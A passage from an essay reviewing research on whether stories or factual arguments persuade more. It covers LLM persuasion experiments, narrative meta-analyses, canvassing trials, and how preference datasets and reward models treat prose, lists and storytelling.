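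Storytelling looks less odd against the overall trend than against the basic prompt. In the third experiment, the number of claims the storytelling models made predicted an average participant attitude of about 70.7, and the actual average was 70.9. Storytelling also came within 0.6 points of the prediction in the other three sets of conversations. The basic prompt stands out in the third experiment, at 1.7 points above its prediction. Models free to choose their own approach evidently did something persuasive besides adding facts.

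This supports the information view. It is good evidence that the storytelling prompt was about as persuasive as its facts would suggest, with no sign that the stories added anything. It is weaker evidence about stories in general, because the trend comes from the same eight prompts.

The information view explains the reward model's effect less well. At 0.30 points per claim, the 1.15 extra claims from the Llama models should have added about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model may have picked replies with more relevant facts, a better tone, or a more direct response to what the participant had just said, none of which a count of claims would measure.

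A more direct test would remove the facts and keep everything else the same, but this is difficult. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, includes a concise AI and one told to avoid facts. The concise AI wrote about half as many words as the standard version but made two thirds as many claims (17.7 against 26.2 per conversation), so length and information can be separated to some extent. The AI told to avoid facts made 7.1 claims per conversation. However, its prompt also ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations, so any loss of persuasion might come from losing those instead.

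### What the storytelling prompt tested

The case against stories depends heavily on one paragraph of instructions, which Hackenburg and colleagues print in their supplement. Under these instructions, the model should act as a canvasser whose strength is "communicating authentic personal experiences". It should open with a brief personal story, include emotional details, invite the user to share similar experiences, weave in relevant facts and end with a hopeful story about change.

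An AI has no personal experiences to share, so the prompt instructs the model to tell a story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person" rather than about itself. That person does not exist, so the model has to invent an acquaintance and a conversation. Participants had read in the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, and some may have wondered who the AI had spoken to. Bernard Tully's story avoids this problem because it does not depend on the narrator having met him.

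The format was also poorly suited to transportation. Green and Brock had people read nine pages about Katie and her sister before anyone asked for their opinion. Here the story was brief, and participants could interrupt it after a single message. They had also just rated the policy and explained their position in writing. When the chatbot then brought up somebody affected by that policy, the purpose would have been fairly obvious, and one way a story might lower resistance is by hiding its purpose.

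The results also cannot show whether the stories absorbed anyone. After the conversation, participants rated how much they enjoyed it, how much they learned, how strong the arguments were and how well the AI understood them. The study did not include a transportation scale or measure counterarguing or identification with a character. If the stories absorbed people and still added nothing, that would be strong evidence against the theory, but if they absorbed no one, the result is little evidence of what an absorbing story would do.

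The models seem to have followed the instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for each strategy, and storytelling scored highest where the prompt had asked for it. But no human checked these grades, and the researchers advise treating them with caution. A high grade also means only that the conversation contained storytelling, not that the story was good.

The choice of topics may also have favoured facts. The positions were all about public policy, and many involved trade-offs such as higher costs or worse urban sprawl. Facts are an obvious way to settle such questions. The researchers based the storytelling prompt partly on Green and Brock's work and partly on field experiments that tried to reduce exclusionary attitudes through conversation. A story about one family may do more to change how people feel about a group than to change their minds about the top rate of income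 tax.

Stories may also help hold people's attention, which these experiments secured largely by paying participants. Participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, and most stayed much longer, but they had already signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political conversation in ordinary life. If stories keep more people reading, they could persuade more people overall, even with a smaller effect on each reader.

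The researchers conclude only that storytelling and similar strategies were less effective than information "as implemented by the LLMs in our context", not that facts persuade better than stories in general. They suggest that AI may be at a disadvantage because people see it as less empathetic.

The strategies people rate as most persuasive may not be the ones that most often change their minds. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examined debates between people and language models, focusing on participants who changed their position. These participants rated personal stories as the models' most persuasive strategy (50%, against 34% for logical appeals). But people changed position most often (83%) when the model had encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources. A small study like this cannot establish which strategy works best, but it suggests that training on ratings of persuasiveness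 could favour stories more than training on changes of opinion would.

### One month later

In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The researchers had also given some participants a single 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of a conversation:

| Format | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect after one month (points) |
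|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Conversation, second round | 8.99 | 3.75 |
| Single message | 6.05 | 3.00 |

In the first round, the conversation initially had a lead of almost 3 points over the single message, but nearly all of that lead had disappeared a month later. An advantage measured right after a conversation may therefore be a poor measure of lasting influence.

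The same could be true of the information prompt's lead over storytelling. The researchers report the follow-up results by format but not by strategy, so we can't tell whether the storytelling conversations had caught up. This matters because researchers claim that lasting effects are one advantage of stories told to human audiences.

### Newer experiments

The information prompt's advantage has not appeared in every study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared exactly the same prompt with a plain instruction to persuade, using newer models. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the AI's position on tuition by 19.6 percentage points and the plain prompt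 by 21.0. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3.

The results depended on the model. The information prompt cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Claude, Gemini and Grok each did better with it by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues show that asking for facts does not reliably make every model more persuasive. But they covered far fewer issues than the 707 in the earlier experiments, so they have not overturned the general finding.

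One possible reason is that newer models use plenty of facts without being asked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused 60 of the original positions and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the increase, although the study did not compare models directly. If a plain prompt already produces many facts, asking for more may achieve little. This could explain the small gains for three of the models, but not the drop for GPT-4.1.

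Evidence about what people do poses a more serious challenge. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions under their own names. In the first of two experiments, the information prompt again did well on attitudes, raising support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. But it increased signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the others.

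The second experiment compared eight strategies, and information about the issue raised the signing rate least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the eight strategies, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

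None of the eight strategies was storytelling, so these experiments do not show that stories would have done better. One strategy aimed to stir up emotion, as many stories do, and it also increased signing. Stories are still worth testing here, since their advantage over statistics in the 2015 meta-analysis was in changing what people intend to do. The information view is strongest when the goal is to change people's opinions about policy and those opinions are measured immediately. A campaign that wants its existing supporters to act has much less reason to rely on facts.

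## Do stories persuade more than arguments, and for longer?

Most experiments on stories compare them with no message or an unrelated one, so they can show that stories persuade, but not that they persuade more than arguments. A council that tested Bernard Tully's story this way would learn whether it changed residents' views. To learn whether the story persuades more than the injury figures, it would have to give the story to some residents and the figures to others. Researchers have run both kinds of test on messages written by people, and the evidence that stories persuade is much clearer than the evidence that they persuade more than arguments.

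### Stories compared with no message

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments that compared stories with control groups. Receiving a story was correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19), intentions (0.17) and behaviour (0.23) that matched the story, although only five studies measured behaviour. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.19 means that the story group's average attitude is about 0.39 standard deviations closer to the story's position than the control group's.

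*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat smaller effect for film, television and radio. The effect averaged 0.24 standard deviations across 63 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one. Dramas meant only to entertain had about the same effect as dramas meant to inform or persuade, though the two kinds mostly covered different topics.

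The setting made more difference. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but 0.11 in field experiments, and the field effect could be due to chance. Laboratory participants have to sit through the whole message, while people at home can talk over it or switch it off.

### Stories compared with other messages

The evidence is less clear when the comparison group also gets a message on the subject. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 experiments that compared a single story with a single message of another kind, such as a brochure. Immediately afterwards, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 54% chance that a random person who got the story would end up closer to the message's position than a random person who got the other message. *Impact of narratives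 on persuasion in health communication*, which pooled 25 studies in 2015, found nearly the same advantage.

Rahmani and colleagues also looked at 14 comparisons between a story and a message with equivalent content but no story. Stories were ahead by 0.23, but the plausible range ran from 0.13 in favor of the other message to 0.60 in favor of the story. This estimate is close to the 0.24 for stories against no message, but that probably doesn't mean ordinary messages persuade nobody, because the two figures come from different experiments and the direct comparisons are too few to give a precise answer.

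Other studies compare stories specifically with statistics. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that which of the two persuaded more depended on how emotionally engaged the audience was. In the 2015 meta-analysis of statistical and narrative evidence, it depended on the outcome measured.

| Meta-analysis | Alternative to the story | Result |
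|---|---|---|
| Oschatz and Marker | A message without a story | Stories ahead by 0.14 |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | A health message without a story | Stories ahead by 0.13 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Equivalent content without a story | Stories ahead by 0.23, but not significantly |
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* | Statistics | Statistics ahead on beliefs and attitudes, stories on intentions |
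| Freling and colleagues | Statistics | Stories ahead when emotional engagement is high, statistics when it is low |

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

These meta-analyses disagree less when each outcome is considered separately. None shows a clear advantage for stories in changing what people believe to be true. Oschatz and Marker found a gap of 0.02, Rahmani and colleagues found one of 0.01, and statistics did better than stories in the 2015 comparison. Stories do better at changing intentions, where Oschatz and Marker found an advantage of 0.16 and Rahmani and colleagues found a less certain 0.11.

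*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* explains this by proposing that beliefs depend mostly on thinking, which statistics appeal to, while intentions depend more on feeling, which stories appeal to. On this account, the council's injury figures would do more to convince a driver that lower limits prevent injuries, and Bernard Tully's story would do more to make the driver slow down on Mill Road.

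The results on attitudes conflict. Oschatz and Marker found stories more persuasive by 0.17, but the 2015 comparison found statistics more persuasive. This may be because the stories were compared with different kinds of message. A brochure can be vague and contain no figures, so a story could easily be more persuasive than the average brochure but less persuasive than good statistics.

Emotional stakes also affect whether stories persuade more. Freling and colleagues found that stories beat statistics when the threat was severe, or when the issue concerned health or affected the audience personally. Statistics won in the opposite cases. Most research on stories is about health, including all but two of the experiments that Oschatz and Marker pooled, so their results may not apply to issues like income tax or planning rules. The same pattern could help explain why the storytelling prompt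 added nothing in the AI experiments on public policy.

These patterns come from comparing different studies, so they could have other causes. For example, experiments on severe threats may also use better stories. Such patterns can also differ between meta-analyses, as they do for format. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker found a larger effect for print than for audio and video (0.23 against 0.08), though that difference could be due to chance.

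Publication bias could have inflated all these averages. Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and a small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so severe bias would tend to make small published studies report larger effects than large studies. Rahmani and colleagues found almost no such tendency in their 377 results, but only 58 of those compared a story with another kind of message. Oschatz and Marker found no clear sign of bias in their results measured after a delay, but with 14 studies the test could easily have missed it.

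Stories might also persuade more people by attracting a larger audience. Participants often enjoy stories more than equivalent information, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that attracting an audience may be their main advantage. But no experiment they pooled compared a story with another message while also letting people choose whether to watch.

### Canvassing with and without stories

Conversation is a different test because both people can tell stories. For *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) worked with local organisations that sent canvassers door to door in Tennessee and California in 2018 to talk about unauthorised immigrants. The researchers surveyed 7,870 registered voters about various topics, then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of visit. Canvassers reached 2,374 of them.

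In the full version, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion and told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were an immigrant. They then asked the voter about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and listened without criticising. Finally, they corrected common misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies. The short version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the exchange of stories. The third group had a one-minute chat about an unrelated subject, such as where they got their news.

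Voters answered further surveys about a week, a month and three to six months later. Averaged over all three, the full version, with stories, improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. The short version, without stories, had an effect of 0.02, which could be due to chance. The difference of 0.06 was statistically significant. Voters who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the inclusive policies in the survey, compared with 29% for those who had an unrelated chat. These averages include people who ended the conversation almost at once. Among those who at least told the canvasser their opinion, the estimated effects were 0.12 for the full version and 0.03 for the short one.

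This is the best evidence that stories can succeed where arguments fail, but the canvassers who exchanged stories also listened without judging, which may lower resistance by itself. Their conversations were also longer, averaging 11 minutes against 5 for the short version. Kalla and Broockman point out that longer conversations did not work better in their second experiment, so length is probably not the explanation.

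The second and third experiments were about transgender people:

| Experiment | Stories in the conversation | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, at the door | From canvasser and voter | 0.08 |
| Immigration, at the door | None | 0.02 |
| Transgender people, at the door | From canvasser and voter, plus a video | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, at the door | Video only | 0.08 |
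| Transgender people, by phone | From canvasser and voter | 0.04 |

The video worked as well alone as it did with the personal stories, so voters apparently did not need to tell their own stories. However, neither experiment on attitudes toward transgender people had a group that heard only arguments. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later distinguished three storytelling strategies that earlier trials had combined. Their evidence supports "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the group concerned.

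Stories may affect prejudice more than other outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on prejudice, but the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A campaign on another subject, such as pension rules, may not benefit as much from using stories.

People can also respect someone's story without changing their minds. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) compared facts and personal experiences as ways of explaining a political view to an opponent. People expected facts to earn more respect, but personal experiences did, especially experiences of harm, because they made the speaker seem more rational. A driver might still decide that Bernard Tully is a reasonable man and vote to keep the limit at 50.

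### Stories on ChangeMyView

Online debates offer far more data than experiments do. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani and colleagues trained models to score how story-like a text is, using the 620 posts and comments that their students had labelled. They then scored 963,253 comments posted on ChangeMyView between January 2013 and August 2015, and checked which ones earned a "delta", the mark that posters give to a comment that changed their view.

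Comments that were more like stories earned more deltas. A rise of one standard deviation in the story score multiplied the odds of a delta by 1.57, after adjusting for comment length and differences between the people involved. About 1.1% of comments earned a delta, so that rise would increase an average comment's chances to roughly 1.8%.

The models also scored five features of each comment separately:

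| Feature | What it measures | Change in the odds of a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Missing details about past events that intrigue the reader | × 1.82 |
| Suspense | Hints about what will happen, with a delay before the outcome | × 1.16 |
| Event sequencing | Events arranged in time | × 1.06 |
| Agency | Clear characters who drive the action | × 1.03 |
| Surprise | Unexpected information that changes the reader's understanding | × 0.89 |

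Characters and a sequence of events, which make a text a story, added very little once the other features were taken into account. Curiosity explained most of the effect. A comment could arouse curiosity without telling much of a story, for example by mentioning that a policy failed without saying why. The result may therefore be better evidence about how to keep a reader interested than about stories.

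Two earlier analyses of ChangeMyView, a case study by Antoniak and colleagues and Nabhani and colleagues' own large-scale analysis, found little connection between stories and deltas. *ARGUS* stresses that measuring how story-like a comment is preserves information that a yes-or-no label loses. That cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the yes-or-no version in *ARGUS* also found a strong link, with the odds of a delta 1.86 times as high for comments that counted as stories. Both earlier analyses used a different model from *ARGUS* to detect stories, which may explain more of the disagreement. If so, the measured link between stories and persuasion depends heavily on which texts a model recognises as stories.

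Even a perfect detector would not show that the stories caused the deltas, because commenters chose for themselves whether to write a story or an argument. People usually tell a personal story when they have one that fits, so the stories on the forum may be more relevant to the debate than the average argument. A commenter with direct experience may also know something that the poster doesn't. In the exchange about "be yourself", the comment may have been persuasive because it gave evidence that the advice had helped somebody, which the commenter could have done in one sentence.

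Some topics may attract more stories and also involve views that people give up more easily. The adjustment for each poster accounts for part of this, but not for a poster who was already wavering when the story arrived. Posters on ChangeMyView have also invited others to change their views, so they are an unusual audience. An experiment could address most of these problems by randomly giving posters the same point as either a story or an argument.

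### What people remember a day later

Stories might also matter more with time, since people can only use information they remember. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this with 985 people and made-up products. Participants guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review of each product was positive, starting from 50%. For one product they got a statistic, such as "4 of 13 reviews were positive". For another they got a single review and a description of the experience behind it. In one example, Justin's sushi fell apart on the plate and his waiter was rude. For a third product they got no information. They guessed again the next day without seeing the information again, and accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $30.

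| | Change in the guess straight afterwards (points) | Change remaining after a day (points) | People who remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 | 5.6 | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 | 12.3 | 61% |

"Remembered correctly" means that people could say whether they had been given a story or a statistic, and whether it was favourable. The statistic had slightly more influence at first, but it lost 73% of that influence within a day, while the story lost about a third. The story therefore had more influence the next day, which measuring only people's first guesses would not have shown.

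Graeber and colleagues trace most of the difference to people confusing similar memories. People mix up numbers about three products more easily than a story like the one about Justin's sushi. The gap between stories and statistics grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. The effect of statistics also lasted longer when people imagined a typical review while reading them. Among people who remembered correctly, stories and statistics kept about the same influence, so stories had the advantage because they were easier to recall, not because they made readers less critical.

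The study compares stories with bare numbers, not with arguments. An argument can explain why a number matters, which may help people remember it. The products were also invented, so participants had no earlier opinions to return to. A resident who reads one leaflet about one road has little to confuse it with, and might remember the injury figures well. Someone who hears twenty statistics in a conversation with a chatbot is more likely to mix them up, although they could keep the opinion after forgetting the facts.

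### Weeks and months later

Oschatz and Marker considered three ways the effects of stories and arguments could change over time. Both could fade at the same rate, because newer messages crowd them out. The effects of stories could fade faster, because absorbed readers don't think carefully about the issue. Or the advantage of stories could grow, because people keep thinking about the characters afterwards. This last possibility is related to the "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more influential some time after people receive it.

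The 14 experiments all measured opinions immediately after the message and again between one and 180 days later. Stories were ahead by 0.14 at first and by 0.16 later, a change that could easily be due to chance. They were also ahead by 0.15 on behaviour, which the experiments could measure only later. Being absorbed in the story explained a small part of the immediate advantage but none of the later one.

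There is no good evidence here that the advantage grows, and there is some that it shrinks. The advantage was smaller in experiments with longer delays, by about 0.002 standard deviations per day of delay. Oschatz and Marker regard this as close to zero and conclude that the advantage persists, but over two months it would add up to about 0.12, most of the average advantage. The estimate is rough and compares different experiments, so it gives reason to doubt that the advantage lasts for many months but doesn't prove that it disappears.

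The results also can't rule out a sleeper effect in the strict sense. Oschatz and Marker measured the gap between stories and other messages, which could stay the same whether both became more influential or both faded. Fading is more likely, because Rahmani and colleagues found that the effect almost always declined when the same experiment measured people both immediately and after a delay. Average effects were similar in experiments that measured opinions immediately (0.27) and in those that measured them after a delay (0.20), but the two groups of experiments differed in other ways.

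These longer experiments do not show the fast forgetting seen with statistics. Stories did not gain the large lead over ordinary health messages that would be expected if those messages faded as quickly as the numbers about products. One likely reason is that a brochure or an educational film gives people more to remember than a single fraction.

### After a correction

People may hold a belief for months and still give it up when somebody challenges it. Green and Brock expected beliefs formed through stories to last, but theories of argument predict that attitudes are harder to change when people have thought hard about the message.

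Psychologists have long known that discredited information can keep influencing people who remember the correction. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether the form of the information matters. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had a good opinion of each of four made-up companies, starting from 50%. For two companies, participants learned only that one analyst thought the company was good or bad. For the other two, the analyst also gave a short explanation, such as praise for the company's leadership. Participants then learned that two of the four analysts, one who had given an explanation and one who hadn't, had been talking about a different company, and gave a final estimate.

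Those estimates should have returned to 50%. They stayed 1.3 points away after a bare verdict and 4.2 points away after a verdict with an explanation. The difference was still about 3 points when participants knew before seeing the information that it was irrelevant. When the explanation was neutral in tone, the difference fell to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. People were also more confident in their estimates after a verdict with an explanation, although those estimates were less accurate.

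The explanation that Musolff and colleagues call a story has no plot. An analyst who says a company is good because its leaders are capable is giving a reason, which is closer to an argument. The experiment shows that a persuasive explanation can keep influencing people after it is corrected, but not that Bernard Tully's story would survive correction better than the council's case for a lower limit, because neither version of the message was a story about particular people. The correction was also unusual because participants learned that the information did not apply, whereas a political opponent would offer reasons to believe the opposite.

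The immigration canvass comes closer to that situation. It took place during the 2018 midterm campaign, while President Trump was repeatedly warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. The full conversation's effect on support for inclusive policies was 0.11 after a week and 0.08 three to six months later, so it lasted despite many opposing messages. But the researchers did not control who heard those messages. The conversations without stories had no clear initial effect, so there was no argument-based change of opinion to compare.

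## What preference datasets reward and penalise

Preference training will steer a model away from stories only if people rate stories lower or rarely get one to choose. The 48-point drop in Community Alignment concerns layout, so the evidence on stories must come from the features Movva and colleagues found for fiction and personal anecdotes. The effects of these features are much smaller, and some favour stories.

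### Finding out what raters liked

Because labels come without reasons, many earlier studies chose a feature in advance, such as length, and checked whether responses with more of it won more often. Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could also find features nobody had thought to test. They removed questions with a single correct answer, such as maths problems, and then took each of the seven datasets through the same steps:

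1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's shows how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from just 32 features, using about four of them for a typical pair. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to capture one recognisable difference, such as paragraphs instead of bullet points.
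3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a plain-language label for it. Another model applies the label to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match it better than chance would.
4. A regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices, with the difference in length held constant.

The regression produces the win-rate change, which compares a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than the other response and when it has less.

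The features explain much of people's choices, but not all. Across five of the datasets, they improved on guessing by an average of 67% as much as an ordinary reward model did. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the figure was only 30%. The researchers also checked the features against reasons that some Community Alignment raters had written down. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair of answers being compared, versus 33% for features picked at random.

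### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the measurable and expressed preferences in a dataset. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses often enough for people's choices to provide evidence about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts those choices. For example, if both answers to every question use bullet points, the labels can't show whether raters would have preferred paragraphs.

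The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on where its responses come from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, and those responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment told a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, so its responses differ more in content. For example, one might recommend a luxury hotel and another a cheap one.

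None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues list for Community Alignment is about stories, characters or anecdotes, so the dataset offers little evidence about storytelling, even though it has the largest penalty on narrative prose. It could still contain a rarer storytelling feature, because 32 features describe a dataset only coarsely. When the researchers allowed 128 features, they found 72 distinct ones in Community Alignment instead of 24.

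### Paragraphs and lists

The table shows the main results on layout. LMArena is a website where visitors vote for one of two chatbots' answers, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Unstructured prose, with no outline or letter template | −35 | 10% |
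| PKU-SafeRLHF | Continuous prose, with no numbered lists or unrelated instructions | −12 | 7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Continuous prose rather than a numbered list | +1 | 9% |
| PRISM | A single general answer, with no lists or steps | +5 | 16% |
| LMArena | No lists, multiple options or steps | +6 | 22% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |

Both Community Alignment results and the last LMArena result are far too large to be due to chance. The smaller results are less certain, because only 7 of 22 features in LMArena, 7 of 16 in PKU-SafeRLHF and 13 of 23 in PRISM were statistically significant.

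In the table, raters prefer structured formatting to paragraphs less consistently than Movva and colleagues conclude. Responses without lists did slightly better on PRISM and LMArena, and one of the two prose features in PKU-SafeRLHF made almost no difference. The 48-point penalty is an extreme case.

Some of that penalty may also come from other kinds of formatting, because the regression behind the 48 points adjusted only for length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes on Compar:IA, a French site similar to LMArena. When the analysis included bold, headers, emoji and code blocks alongside lists, a one-standard-deviation increase in lists went with 6.6% higher odds of winning. Without the other formatting, the figure was 16.8%. Bold had the strongest link, at 19.0%. Answers with lists often have bold text and headings too, so an analysis that ignores those will overstate the effect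 of lists.

Raters in the Community Alignment dataset disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, and the preference varied with age, gender and education. A reward model trained on all the raters' labels together will mostly learn the majority's preference, so a user who prefers paragraphs may still get bullet points.

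### Stories and anecdotes

Many of the story labels describe what a response lacks, so a negative win-rate change can favour stories. In Tulu, a mixture of datasets for training open models, the feature "does not use imaginative or fictional storytelling" has a win-rate change of −12 points, meaning that responses without storytelling lost more often.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change (points) | Which responses did better |
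|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | No imaginative or fictional storytelling | −12 | Those with storytelling |
| Tulu | Creative or narrative content instead of analysis | −8 | Those with analysis |
| Tulu | Imaginative, descriptive narrative prose | −4 | Those without it |
| LMArena | Creative content, not factual | −3 | Factual ones |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | Those with anecdotes or encouragement |
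| Reddit | General advice, not personal anecdotes | +7 | Those with general advice |
| PRISM | Impersonal, practical advice, not anecdotes or digressions | −6 | Those with anecdotes or digressions |
| HH-RLHF | Guidance or questions instead of personal opinions or experiences | −3 | Those with opinions or experiences |

None of these effects comes close to 48 points, and as many penalise stories or personal accounts as favour them. Tulu's two largest effects here are probably real, since 15 of its 19 features were significant. Reddit's 10-point effect is probably real too, since only two features in that dataset had a larger positive effect. The results from PRISM, HH-RLHF and LMArena are more likely to be due to chance.

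In the Tulu results, storytelling wins in one row and loses in the next, probably because people were asking for different things. Someone who asks for a bedtime story will want a response that tells one, but someone who asks for an analysis of a contract won't. The method can't confirm this explanation because it takes features from the responses alone, without looking at the prompts. Two LMArena results are consistent with it, though neither is clearly significant. Creative content did slightly worse than factual content overall, but responses that went straight into the creative writing a user had requested gained 5 points.

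Reddit data is weak evidence of how people would react to an AI's anecdotes, because people wrote the comments and may have lived through what they describe. The "preferred" comment is the one with at least twice as many upvotes. PRISM's responses came from AI models, and the feature "uses first-person, shares personal experiences/opinions" gained only 2 points there. That feature combines experiences with opinions, so the result is weak evidence about either.

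Movva and colleagues compared twelve features across five datasets by having a model label 10,000 pairs from each. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. For example, flippant jokes were rewarded on Reddit and LMArena but penalised on HH-RLHF. One feature was about offering emotional support or anecdotes instead of advice, but none was about storytelling. Developers often combine several datasets, so a preference for anecdotes in one may cancel out a preference against them in another.

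### What a 48-point gap means for a reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a gap in win rates into a gap in reward. Take two responses of equal length, one in paragraphs and one with a list. Movva and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses, so the 48 points should fall evenly on either side of 50%. The paragraphs then win 26% of the time and the list 74%. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these:

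r(paragraphs) − r(list) = ln(0.26/0.74) ≈ −1.05

A reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score the paragraphs about one point lower. The effect on a model's writing depends on how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores.

By the same calculation, the effects on stories are small. Tulu's 12 points in favour of storytelling correspond to a reward difference of 0.24, and its 8 points against creative or narrative content correspond to a difference of 0.16.

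A story could still lose the full point because of its layout. Suppose a reward model trained on Community Alignment scores Bernard Tully's story against the injury figures in bullet points. It would mark the story down by about 1.05 for being in paragraphs, even if every rater would have been happy to read a story. The injury figures would lose the same amount if the council wrote them as a paragraph. The council can easily turn its argument into a list, but doing that to Tully's story would spoil it.

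### Reward models and formatting

The calculation assumes that a reward model learns people's preferences accurately. For formatting, it may learn them in an exaggerated form.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 response pairs from the training data of several popular open reward models. When only one response was structured, for example with a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then made new pairs by having a language model rewrite the same answer with and without list formatting. Preference models (reward models, and chatbots acting as judges) favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time. Because the content stayed roughly the same, these pairs are better evidence than the correlations found by Movva and colleagues that formatting itself affects the score.

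The 65.5% and 89.5% figures come from different pairs, so the jump between them does not prove that the models exaggerated the preference for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 of the rewritten pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of them, so people evidently liked the lists in these pairs too. Of the five biases in the study, reward models came closest to human judgement on this one.

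*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a larger gap. Two people and five AI judges compared 30 pairs of answers with and without markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold and bullet points. The people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, which is within the margin of error of no preference. Four of the AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Two annotators are too few to establish what people prefer, but the result suggests that developers who use AI judges in place of human raters may reward formatting more than people would.

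A reward model can also learn a strong bias from very few labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting to a clean dataset, always marking the formatted answer as preferred. Bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and list pairs 1.4%, yet the standard reward model came to prefer bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Real labels rarely isolate formatting like this, because a rater who picks a list may also be picking better content. Still, a mild preference among raters could plausibly become a strong one in the reward model. The paper's own training method brought both figures close to 50%, so developers can correct this kind of bias once they know about it.

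None of these studies tested stories. They show that responses written in paragraphs may be penalised more than raters intended, and this would also apply to stories written in paragraphs.

### When neither response is a story

Training can also work against stories without penalising them, because raters never see one. Suppose raters would love a good story about speed limits, but the model that writes the candidate responses always produces two lists of pros and cons. The raters choose the better list, so the reward model learns which lists are good but nothing about stories. Training then makes good lists more common, while nothing in the reward encourages stories, and the next round of candidates may contain even fewer of them.

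There is good evidence that candidate responses are often too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment, examined responses from 21 leading models. It found that the usual ways of collecting preference data produce candidates too similar to capture the diversity of people's preferences, even on two of the main ways in which values differ around the world. Prompting a model to write deliberately different responses helped considerably. The paper studied values, but the same remedy should work for stories. A developer could instruct the model to write one of the four candidates as a story, and the labels would then show whether people liked it.

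Some datasets contain many stories, but they can't show whether people prefer stories to arguments if every option is a story. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive stories written by AI. At each point, a player chose how the story should continue. These choices show only which plot turns people enjoy.

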